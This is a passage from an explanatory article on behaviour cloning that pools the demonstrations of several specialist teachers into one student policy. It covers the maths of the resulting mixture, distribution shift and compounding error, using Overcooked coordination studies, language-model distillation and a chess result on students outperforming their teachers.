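# Behaviour cloning of several expert teachers into one student policy: coverage, distribution shift and the limits of pooled demonstrations

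## Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a decision-making system by example. Someone records what a competent performer did in many situations, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it predicts the recorded actions. Researchers used the method for autonomous driving as early as 1988, and it has since spread to robotics, games and language models. The performer can be a person or another trained system. When it is a trained system, it is usually called the teacher, and the system that learns from it is called the student. A student can have more than one teacher. For example, an engineer with five systems, each good at one task, can record all five and train a single student on the pooled records.

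### Situations, actions and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built to study teamwork in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Players carry three onions to a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and take it to a serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points for every player. At each step a player picks one of six actions: four moves, standing still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player. In one kitchen, neither cook can deliver a soup alone. In another, the better but less obvious plan is to pass onions across a counter rather than carry them around it to the pot.

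A situation, or state, is a complete description of the game at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they hold, what lies on the counters and how full each pot is. A local observation is the part of the state available to one player. The standard two-player game is fully observable, according to *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), so each player observes the whole state. If each cook could see only their own half of the kitchen, a cook would get the same observation whether an unseen partner held an onion or a dish, and a cook relying on that observation alone would have to treat the two states alike. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), which extends the game to three cooks, defines the problem in this more general way, with each cook acting on local information. An ego-centric sample is one record of a single cook's observation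 and the action that followed.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. If a cook is holding an onion and facing a pot with two onions in it, a sensible policy might give "interact" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other five actions.

One game from start to finish is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. Both of the studies above use H = 400. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a team that serves six soups has a return of 120. Since policies involve chance, the fair comparison is between expected returns, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write as

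J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where π is the policy and r₁ is the reward at the first step. Many training algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. With the factor of 0.99 that Sheng and Paleja use in training, a soup served 100 steps into the game counts for about 7.3 points instead of 20.

The last definition needs more care. The visitation distribution of a policy describes how often that policy meets each situation when it acts in a given environment. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, define it by taking the probability of being in situation s at each step and averaging over the steps:

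d(s) = (1/H) · [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_H = s)].

If a cook spends on average 12 of the 400 steps facing a pot with an onion in hand, these situations have a combined weight of 0.03. The weights depend on both the policy and the kitchen. In the same kitchen, a cook who always passes onions across the counter will almost never stand at the pot, so the weight of these situations falls to nearly zero. A new partner can also change the weights, because the partner is part of the environment from the cook's viewpoint.

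### Copying as prediction

Behaviour cloning treats acting as a prediction problem. The training set pairs each observation with the action the demonstrator took. The student, usually a neural network, takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each of six actions. Carroll and colleagues call this a traditional classification task. It has the same form as labelling photographs, with labels such as "interact" and "left" instead of "cat" and "dog".

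The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the recorded actions:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where N is the number of samples and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the student's probability for the recorded action aᵢ given the observation oᵢ.

In one sample, the recorded cook used "interact" to put the third onion in the pot. If the student gives that action a probability of 0.8, the loss on the sample is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gives the action a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, roughly ten times as much. That is worse than guessing uniformly among the six actions, which would give a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. Training also corrects the larger error more strongly. In the standard network design, a softmax layer converts raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the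 recorded action's score has magnitude one minus that action's probability. This magnitude is 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

A cruder alternative to cross-entropy is to count the samples on which the student picks a different action from the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues take this count as the textbook starting point. A sample counts as a match whether the student gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.8 or 0.99, whereas cross-entropy assigns a lower loss to 0.99.

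The formula does not include the reward, so a student can learn to cook from these records without any signal about whether soup gets made. This is much of the method's appeal in fields where a good example is easier to produce than a good scoring rule. But without the reward, the formula can penalise a harmless disagreement (stepping left before up instead of up before left) as heavily as one that ruins the dish. The formula averages over the recorded situations, so the demonstrator's visitation distribution determines how much each situation counts. Morin and colleagues express the hope that with enough samples the student's policy will come close to the expert's, and that its return will then come close as well.

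Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the prompt and the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon is the length of the answer. Fine-tuning one model on another model's answers is behaviour cloning, though developers more often call it supervised fine-tuning or offline distillation.

### Teachers and human demonstrators

Much of the early work on behaviour cloning copied people, who are expensive to record. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between humans for each kitchen. Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 participants for their human study, and the part with teams of two people and one machine produced 90 recorded games. These records show only the action each person took at each moment, not how close they came to choosing another. To find out what the same person would have done two tiles further left, a researcher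 has to bring them back, and Foster and colleagues note that such access to an expert can be costly or infeasible.

A teacher here is a trained, frozen policy, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can give the policy a situation, including one it never reached by itself, and read off a probability for every action. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, call this case policy cloning and argue that only copying recorded samples wastes some of what such a teacher can provide. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, ran their language-model teachers as separate services alongside the student's training and found that querying them added almost no time.

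Querying a teacher still has two drawbacks. First, someone has to produce the situation to be queried, which for a robot requires a simulator or real hardware. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on dexterous robot manipulation with many specialists, considered an interactive method that needs repeated rounds in the environment, but settled on cloning pooled records of successful attempts. Second, a teacher returns probabilities for any input, and these may be poor guidance when the input is far from what the teacher was trained on.

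### Why train specialists and then combine them

The reasons for training several narrow policies before a single general one are mostly practical. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error on a reward, needs a different set-up for each kind of task. Ma and colleagues give the example of language models, where mathematics training checks final answers, software training runs code in a sandbox, and instruction-following training uses written marking criteria. Separate teams can build these set-ups in parallel, and a failed run in one does not affect the others. Narrow tasks can also make learning easier. In *AdaDexTrack*, restricting each specialist to one family of similar motions left it fewer behaviours to explore and sped up training. Sometimes the division follows from the task, as with Sheng and Paleja's separate teacher for each player position.

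Specialising may make a teacher worse at everything else, a form of forgetting that *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) lists among the properties of specialist teachers. So the specialists have to be combined, and copying is one of several ways to do it.

Joint reinforcement learning trains one policy on all the tasks at once, without specialists, using a separate reward for each task, but progress on one task can undo progress on another. A variant trains on the tasks one after another. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with this variant, the model's skill in mathematics declined while it trained on software. Weight averaging merges the specialists' parameters with no further training. It requires networks of the same shape and works best when they have not moved far from a common starting point. The remaining option keeps every specialist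 and adds a selector to decide which one acts. This preserves each specialist's skill, but the operator must store and serve them all. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, describe this burden for robot planners, where N domains require N separate models of nine billion parameters each.

Two studies of language models measured how well these options work, except for the selector. Ma and colleagues used three domains and a scale on which 0 is the score of the model before specialisation and 1 is the score of the specialist in its own domain. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, measured how much of six specialists' average gain the combined model recovered.

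| Way of combining | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.88 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 0.78 | not tested |
| Plain averaging of weights | 0.33 | 24.1% |
| Adding up each specialist's weight changes | 0.86 | 37.1% |
| Copying recorded outputs | 0.82 | 10.7% to 24.2% |

Copying does fairly well in the first column, slightly behind joint training, but badly in the second. Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to how far their specialists had moved from the model that was to absorb them, after heavy fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Most earlier studies used specialists that had stayed close. This explanation is plausible, but the two columns also differ in models, tasks and scoring. The six specialists led the starting model by only 3.6 points on average, so a one-point change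 in benchmark score shifts the figures in the second column by 28 percentage points.

At large scale the method has a better record than that column suggests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, along with others for writing and general question-answering, then used their outputs to train one final model. Models trained on this data performed only marginally below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. The next version, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), kept the specialists but replaced the joint reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student acts and a teacher supervises it in the situations it reaches.

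### The situations a student reaches

That change of method responds to a weakness in all imitation from recorded demonstrations. Every sample in a pool of demonstrations describes a situation that some teacher reached. Pooling helps because different teachers reach different situations. For example, a cook trained on the onion side of the counter supplies observations that the cook on the serving side never has, so a student trained on both sets of records has examples from each side. After training, however, the student's own actions determine which situations it meets next.

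Suppose the student copies well but once puts an onion in the corner where the clean dishes belong. No teacher ever left an onion there. The student will still output six probabilities for this kitchen, but no training sample ever corrected them, so they depend on how the network extrapolates from other kitchens. A second mistake is now more likely than the first was, which is the start of what researchers call compounding error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the policy acts for itself.

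Carroll and colleagues saw a similar problem in a cooking game. The players they cloned from human games sometimes got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck player take a random action. Each kitchen's models were built from about 16 games, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the problem, and more games would have helped. But competent players seldom keep walking into each other for long, so even a very large pool of their games might contain few examples of how to get unstuck.

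## How several teachers are recorded and copied into one student

Sheng and Paleja's cooking agent is the clearest published example of the whole procedure, from specialised teachers to a single student. They designed it to join people it had never played with, in kitchens with two or three cooks, and to take any player's position. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, first builds a pool of complete teams and trains a predictor to recognise those teams from their play. It then trains one teacher for each position and copies the teachers into one policy. Only this last stage is behaviour cloning, but the earlier ones determine which situations the records contain.

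### One teacher for each position

The pool holds five teams, each trained by reinforcement learning for 30 million steps. During training, a cook earns the usual points plus two small bonuses. One rewards actions that make a useful response by a teammate more likely within the next four steps, such as leaving an onion where a partner can reach it. The other rewards teams for behaving differently from the rest of the pool. Sheng and Paleja then freeze all five teams and use their members as practice partners for the teachers.

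The predictor is a small neural network that takes the last 20 steps of play and estimates which of the five teams produced them. Its input lists each tracked cook's tile, facing direction, held object and action. It outputs a probability p(m) for each team m and a learned summary c of the recent play. The teachers, and later the student, receive c as an extra input.

A kitchen with three cooks needs three teachers. Teacher 1 always plays as cook 1, teacher 2 as cook 2 and teacher 3 as cook 3. Frozen partners, drawn from the pool with equal probability, fill the other positions, and only the teacher's own parameters change. Besides the points from cooking, the teacher earns a bonus for steering the team towards the kind of play that the pool's better teams show. If S(m) is the quality of team m on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated quality of play at step t is

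Q(t) = p(1)·S(1) + p(2)·S(2) + … + p(5)·S(5),

and the bonus is 0.5 · [Q(t + 10) − Q(t)]. A rise from 0.60 to 0.62 over ten steps earns 0.01, which is tiny beside the 20 points for a soup. Sheng and Paleja kept it small so that a teacher would not chase the predictor's approval at the expense of cooking. Each teacher trains for 50 million steps, which takes about three days on one GPU, so a three-cook kitchen needs roughly nine GPU-days of teacher training before any copying starts.

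### From games to pooled records

Recording begins once the teachers have finished training. Teacher i plays games in position i with partners from the pool, and at every step the software saves three items: the teacher's own observation o, the summary c and the teacher's action a. It saves neither the reward nor the partners' observations and actions, although c carries some trace of what the partners did. With n positions, the training set is the union

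D = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ, where Dᵢ = {(oₜ, cₜ, aₜ) for every step t of teacher i's games}.

A 400-step game adds 400 records, all from one position, even though three cooks are acting. Recording every position therefore takes at least three games, one for each teacher.

Each of these records is an ego-centric sample. The term comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, where a machine has to cooperate with teammates it does not know. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) uses "ego agent" for the single agent that the designer controls, and *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for the field, treats all the other agents as one joint policy. Ego-centric pooling treats each teacher in turn as the ego agent, so records from cook 1 and cook 3 have the same format and can go into one training set. A student trained on joint records, each containing all three observations and all three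 actions, would have to control the whole team, which is no use when the other cooks are people.

The student then draws random batches from D and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with c as a second input:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aₖ | oₖ, cₖ).

This formula does not include the index i, so the student has no input identifying the teacher that produced a record. It must infer from o and c what the cook in its place should do, which is often easy because the observation shows the cook's position. Where two teachers had matching inputs but chose different actions, the student learns a mixture of those actions. The formula also weights every record equally, so a teacher with twice as many recorded games has twice the influence on the average.

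Walls can confine a teacher to the situations that arise in its own position. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes the two-player version of Forced Coordination, one of the three kitchens that Sheng and Paleja used for their main tests, as putting the cooks in separate areas. However long a teacher plays in one area, its recordings will not cover the other. Habit has a similar effect where there are no walls. In the Pipeline kitchen, the efficient strategy is for each cook to handle one part of a chain and pass objects along, so a teacher that plays its part well leaves the other parts to its partners, including any it could have done itself.

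Carroll and colleagues provide some evidence that position matters this much. When they swapped the two players' starting places in their tests, the scores changed most in the asymmetric kitchens, such as Forced Coordination. A student with records from only one position would probably do badly after such a swap. Sheng and Paleja's student has examples from every position and from play with partners of several styles.

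### The student's own moves in its input

After training, the predictor keeps computing the summary c from the last 20 steps of play, which now include the student's own moves. One odd move therefore stays in the predictor's window for 20 decisions, a twentieth of a game. Suppose the student walks into a counter twice and then returns to the right tile. The teachers' records contain the observation o it sees there, but they may not contain the pair (o, c), because no teacher arrived that way. If the unfamiliar summary leads to another odd move, that move enters the window too. This is an inference from the design, as Sheng and Paleja did not measure what happens to the summary when the student drifts.

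The predictor learned to tell only five complete teams apart. At deployment, one cook is the student and the others may be people, so the predictor has to describe a new team's play in terms of those five. The teachers trained in similar mixed teams, with one member from outside the pool, but not with the student's mistakes.

Robot navigation offers a more direct test of whether a policy's own history can mislead it. *MOON* (2026) studied four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers took 915 moments when a policy had just strayed more than two metres from its route and ran the policy twice from each, once with its visual history and once with that history erased. Erasing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%, but when the policies were on route, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. The history seemed to keep the policies going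 straight. Just after a forward step off the route, they carried on without turning in 48% of cases with their history and 11% without it, while an expert that knew the shortest path did so in about 2%.

These results only partly support the inference. At a later point in the same kind of episode, deleting only the frames from after the deviation raised success from 13.1% to 16.3%, while deleting the whole history raised it to 26.3%. Most of the harm came from having a long history rather than from the record of the mistake. The harm also grew with the length of the history, from 3.5 percentage points with two remembered steps to 13.2 with the full history, so a window of 20 steps may keep it small.

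Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trace similar failures in robot arms to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by competent operators contain very few of them. In one simulated task, a robot had to count its button presses while entering a seven-digit password. When the researchers also trained the network to predict this count, its accuracy improved on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the rate of successful entries fell from 56% to 19%. They instead fed the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that clumsy and clean attempts produce nearly the same input. Sheng and Paleja's summary also compresses the past, but it was trained to tell teams apart, which does not require it to discard the traces of a clumsy move.

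### Results with simulated, language-model and human partners

Sheng and Paleja tested the finished student in Forced Coordination, Pipeline and a third kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks have unequal access to ingredients. Each kitchen had a two-cook and a three-cook version. They compared the student with four kinds of agent that also learn without human data. Self-play agents train with copies of themselves. FCP trains an agent with partners from different random seeds and stages of training. MEP trains an agent with a population of partners that receives a bonus for varied behaviour. GAMMA is a generative method that builds on MEP.

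In tests with simulated partners of a familiar kind and three random seeds per method, the student's clearest gains came in Pipeline, where the cooks must complete a long chain of hand-offs before any onion reaches a pot. The student scored 231.7 against 198.8 for MEP with two cooks, and 148.3 against 126.6 with three. With three cooks, however, all the learned agents scored below a simple passing routine that the researchers had written by hand. In the two-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion source stands close to the pot, plain self-play scored 800.9 against the student's 775.7.

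The next test used partners from outside the training pool. GPT-5-mini, a language model, was given a manual of the game and a personality, and chose one of the six basic actions at every step. The agreeable partner gave way and helped with hand-offs, the extraverted one took the lead, and the neurotic one hesitated when the best action was unclear. Across the 18 settings (three personalities in six kitchen versions), the student beat FCP in all 18 and MEP in 13. It averaged 186.9, about 18% more than the best baseline, GAMMA, at 158.6. MEP averaged 133.7 and FCP 110.6. These averages give more weight to kitchens where points come easily. Sheng and Paleja present the prompted personalities as controlled variation in style rather than as stand-ins for people.

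The study had 30 participants. Ten each played with one machine partner, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each joined by one machine. Everyone played all three kitchens with MEP, GAMMA and the student, taking these partners in random order. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so that its speed gave the machine no advantage. The players were not allowed to talk.

The student did significantly better than both rivals in two of the six kitchen versions. In two-cook Pipeline, teams scored 251.4 with the student, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. The corrected p-values were 0.039 against MEP and 0.0039 against GAMMA. The latter is the smallest value this type of two-sided test can give with ten participants and this correction, which would mean that all ten scored higher with the student than with GAMMA. In three-cook Forced Coordination, the scores were 479.1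 with the student, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA, with p = 0.035 for both comparisons.

The manual for the language-model partners lists 3 points for each onion put in a pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, in addition to the 20 for serving it. If the human scores include the onion and pickup points, a complete soup is worth 34 points, and the lead over MEP in Pipeline is about one soup per game.

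Sheng and Paleja report no significant gain in two-cook Forced Coordination, three-cook Pipeline or either version of Asymmetric Advantages. With only ten participants or pairs per comparison, a moderate difference could easily be missed, so these results do not show that the methods are equally good. But the student had beaten MEP by 75.8% in three-cook Pipeline with language-model partners, which suggests that gains in simulated tests may not carry over to human partners.

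### Where the gains come from

These scores do not measure how well the copying worked. Sheng and Paleja do not compare the student with its teachers, and the student could still beat MEP even if it played worse than each teacher in that teacher's position. They also did not train a student without pooling, for instance on one teacher's records alone, and they do not state how many records the pool contained. At 100 games per teacher, a three-cook kitchen would give 120,000 records, but the real number could be very different.

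The student also differs from its rivals in several other ways, including the bonuses that shaped the team pool and the steering bonus for the teachers. Sheng and Paleja tested the bonus for prompting useful responses separately, on complete teams with 12 random seeds. In two-cook Pipeline, it raised the mean return by 16.5%, from 191.2 to 222.7. The student's lead over MEP in the same kitchen, with simulated partners, was also 16.5%. The match is a coincidence because the two experiments compare different things, but the bonus result shows that an earlier stage can produce a gain of this size without any pooling. The student's scores are therefore evidence for the method as a whole, and they do not show how much pooling contributed.

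An earlier system for the same game comes closer to isolating the effect of copying. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) started with 36 specialists. Most were each trained to cooperate with one partner that had a peculiar preference, such as an aversion to picking up dishes. They pooled the specialists' records and used them to train a plain behaviour-cloning student that saw only the current state. They then paired the student with new partners and divided its return with each by that of a specialist trained for that partner. Across five kitchens, the student averaged 0.40 of the specialists' return, ranging from 0.94 in a kitchen where the cooks work in separate zones to 0.10 in one with several recipes and a shared workspace.

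The ratio reflects more than what copying loses, because the comparison specialist had trained with the new partner and the student had never encountered it. Some of the shortfall came from missing information about the partner. A second student, which also received records of up to five recent games with the same partner, reached 0.57.

Wang and colleagues also reduced the pool in one kitchen, first by removing partners and then by removing games. The totals below assume that every partner contributed the stated number of games.

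| Partners | Games per partner | Total games | Return of the cloned student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 250 | 9,000 | 26.2 |
| 36 | 200 | 7,200 | 23.7 |
| 24 | 250 | 6,000 | 21.5 |
| 36 | 150 | 5,400 | 17.8 |
| 12 | 250 | 3,000 | 15.3 |

The student's return fell by over 40% when the number of partners dropped from 36 to 12, but the total number of games dropped too. Return fell steadily with the total number of games, however the researchers reduced that total, and the student with 24 partners did better than the one with 36 partners and slightly fewer games. A larger pool helped in these experiments, but it remains unclear whether variety adds anything beyond size. An experiment that held the total number of games fixed while changing the number of teachers would separate the two.

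Giving the student a longer history is not a dependable fix either. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of student that use history on pooled records from a harder version of the game, where each cook has a restricted view and recipes change after every delivery. With unfamiliar teammates, the students often scored below random baselines and did not improve with further play. The harder game deducts points for wrong deliveries, and a cook that moves at random seldom delivers anything, so it loses few points. The comparison may therefore make the students look worse than they are, but the scoring does less to explain why they did not improve.

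### Experts that advise a student while it plays

In all the systems above, the teachers or other trained agents play and the student learns from the files. Zhu, Ding and Zhang (2024), in *Multi-Expert Distillation for Few-Shot Coordination*, reversed this arrangement. They also begin with a population of specialists, in this case pairs of agents that trained together. During the student's training, one member of a pair stays in the game as a partner and the student takes the other member's place. The displaced member acts as the expert. At every step it receives the situation that the student has reached and advises an action, a′, and the student minimises

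L = −Σ log π(a′ₜ | history, oₜ).

Zhu and colleagues use almost the same formula as Sheng and Paleja but collect the data differently. In Sheng and Paleja's records, the labelled action is the one that led to the next observation. In Zhu and colleagues' training, the student's own action leads to the next observation and the expert only supplies the label, so the student also gets labels for the situations its mistakes lead to. Choosing the expert is simple because each partner has exactly one counterpart that learned to play with it.

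The history in this formula covers several games with the same partner, and a small matrix game shows why that is useful. Each player picks one of six actions, which are divided into three groups. Both players earn 1 if they choose from the same group and 0 otherwise. A student that knows nothing about its partner can average at most 1/3 in the first round. If it remembers the result, it can repeat a success or rule out a group after a failure, and so average 2/3 in the second round and 1 in the third. Zhu and colleagues' student started at 1/3 and improved in later rounds as it eliminated wrong actions. Because the student played the training games itself, the histories it learned from included its own failed guesses.

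Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on a task in which two agents move a box to one of eight exits, and on a version of Overcooked with six recipes. In both, it needed far fewer steps of play than three reinforcement-learning methods that started from scratch. In Overcooked, it matched them in the first game with a partner and improved markedly in the second. However, they did not compare it with a student that copied the experts' own recorded games. Such a student would also have had expert labels, which alone could explain the speed, so the experiment does not show how much the student gained by playing for itself.

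## What the student learns from the pooled data

Where teachers acted differently in the same situation, a student like Sheng and Paleja's learns a mixture of their actions. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any policy, the student converges to a weighted average of the teachers' policies. A teacher's weight in a situation depends on how many records it supplied and how often it reached that situation, not on how well it played there.

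### The visitation-weighted mixture

Let o stand for everything the student receives as input (for the cooking student, the observation together with the summary of recent play). Teacher i supplies a share αᵢ of the records, meets o with frequency dᵢ(o), and then takes action a with probability πᵢ(a | o). A random record from the pool contains o with probability

d(o) = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(o),

and it contains both o and a with probability Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(o) πᵢ(a | o). The ratio of these two probabilities is the frequency of action a among the pool's records of o:

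π̄(a | o) = Σᵢ wᵢ(o) πᵢ(a | o), where wᵢ(o) = αᵢ dᵢ(o) / Σⱼ αⱼ dⱼ(o).

By Bayes' rule, the weight wᵢ(o) is the probability that teacher i produced a record, given that the record contains o. *Di-BM* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, builds the same formula into its policy, where a gating network computes the weights. Plain behaviour cloning has no gating network, and these weights reflect the make-up of the pool.

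To check that the student converges to π̄, write the pooled cross-entropy loss for unlimited data as an average over situations:

L(π) = −Σₒ d(o) Σₐ π̄(a | o) log π(a | o).

Adding and subtracting log π̄(a | o) splits this into two parts:

L(π) = Σₒ d(o) H(π̄(· | o)) + Σₒ d(o) KL(π̄(· | o) ‖ π(· | o)).

Here H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Only the KL term depends on the student, so the loss is lowest when π equals π̄ in every situation that some teacher visits. Any excess over that minimum is the average KL divergence from the mixture to the student. The single-teacher version of this result is standard in robotics, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based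 Policies* (2026) gives it as the usual justification for behaviour cloning.

The entropy part remains however well the student trains. It splits further, into the randomness of the teachers themselves and their disagreement with one another:

H(π̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ H(πᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄).

The final loss may therefore be high even when the student copies the pool perfectly, because the teachers act randomly or differently from one another. Where d(o) is zero, both parts of the loss are zero whatever the student does, so the data do not directly constrain its behaviour there.

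### Two teachers in one kitchen

Suppose teachers A and B each supply half of a pool of 20,000 cooking records. In one situation, a cook stands beside the counter with an onion in hand. Teacher A always puts the onion on the counter for its partner, and teacher B always steps up to carry it round to the pot. Teacher A meets this situation in 9% of its steps and teacher B in 1%, so the pool contains 900 records of "interact" and 100 of "up". The weight of teacher A is

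w_A = (0.5 × 0.09) / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.9,

and the student converges to a probability of 0.9 for "interact" and 0.1 for "up". Its loss in this situation is then about 0.325, which is the entropy of the mixture. A student with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would have a loss of about 0.362, and the difference of 0.037 is its KL divergence from the mixture.

If the student samples from its probabilities, it puts the onion on the counter on about 90% of visits and walks off with it on the rest. Because it draws again on each visit, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of following teacher A for ten visits in a row, so it will often switch plans within a game. If it always takes the most likely action, which researchers call greedy play, it follows teacher A every time and never uses teacher B's action. A setting called temperature, τ, covers the range between sampling and greedy play by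 raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the student samples from its original probabilities, at τ = 0.5 the probability of teacher A's action rises from 0.9 to about 0.99, and as τ approaches zero, play becomes greedy.

The engineer can shift these weights by changing how much each teacher records. If teacher B supplied nine times as many records as teacher A, the two would have equal weight in this situation, and with more than that, the greedy student would switch to teacher B. How often a teacher visits a situation is sometimes a poor guide to its skill there. A cook that gets stuck against a counter may spend a hundred steps there and so dominate the mixture in a spot where it plays badly.

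The student often doesn't have to compromise between teachers. In Forced Coordination, where walls separate the cooks, each teacher's weight is one on its own side and zero on the other, so the mixture reproduces each teacher exactly. Problems arise where teachers overlap and follow incompatible plans, so *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) pools only the records from states where the experts' actions agree.

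### Recorded actions and full probabilities

A recorded action is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. An engineer with access to the teacher could instead save the probabilities themselves and train the student on

L = −(1/N) · Σₖ Σₐ π_teacher(a | oₖ) log π(a | oₖ).

If the teacher samples its actions when it plays, the two losses have the same average, so the mixture π̄ minimises both. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) states the same result for language models: the loss from fine-tuning on a teacher's text is an unbiased estimate of the loss from matching its full probabilities, up to a constant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider of a commercial model usually releases only the text, so many developers cannot match the full probabilities directly.

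Recording only the teacher's chosen actions adds sampling noise that recording its full action probabilities avoids. Suppose a teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the pool contains ten records of its choice in the same situation. The frequency of the more likely action in those records will typically miss 0.7 by about 0.14. A single record of the full probabilities gives 0.7 exactly.

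Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, turned this intuition into a theorem for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They compared a student that trains on observed labels with one that trains on an ideal teacher's predictions, both by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each sample. The two students converge to the same parameters, but they scatter around them differently on the way. If C is the gradient noise at the solution with observed labels and C′ the noise with the teacher's predictions, then

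C − C′ ⪰ E[Var(y | x) · vvᵀ],

where x is the teacher's input, v the part of it that the student receives, and y the label. The advantage of the teacher's predictions is thus largest when labels vary a lot for the same input, and it vanishes when the input determines the label. Their ideal teacher predicts the average label for each input. In behaviour cloning this assumption holds automatically, because the labels are the teacher's own actions. Neural networks are not generalised linear models, however, so for them the theorem is only a guide, though Xie and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments that included a small language model.

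The equivalence no longer holds if the records contain only the teacher's most likely action. A teacher that gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 then looks as certain as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and the student converges to a different policy. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) measured the resulting drop in performance on four Atari games. Their teachers estimated the future score from each action, and the researchers turned these estimates into a probability distribution.

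| Game | Student trained on the best action only | Student trained on the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The figures are percentages of the teacher's score. Rusu and colleagues suggest that training on the best action alone can amplify noise from the teacher's own training, because the student learns one action as correct even when the teacher rated another almost as highly. Training on the teacher's full distribution over actions did better in all four games, but by a wide margin only in Breakout. The researchers also used these same games to tune the method.

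How much full probabilities help depends on how accurate they are. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one that is right most often. Full probabilities can also take up a lot of storage. A cooking agent has six actions, so they would have added only a few numbers to each of Sheng and Paleja's records, but a language model may have about 150,000 tokens to choose from at every step. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore keeps only the 15 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.01% of the vocabulary. Because these are saved in advance, the teacher doesn't have to run during training, and each training step takes 38% less time.

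### How a student can beat every teacher

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all experts face the same situations and have equal weight, a student that samples from their mixture cannot outperform the best expert on a single decision. Its expected reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

A greedy student, which always plays its most probable move, can outperform the experts because it picks the move with the most combined support from them. Suppose one expert gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and a blunder 0.6, while another gives the same good move 0.4 and a different blunder 0.6. Their average gives the good move 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. A student that samples from this average plays the good move 40% of the time, as often as either expert, but a greedy student plays it every time.

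Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with people as the experts. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three networks on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the text of a game character by character, without seeing the board or being told the rules. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

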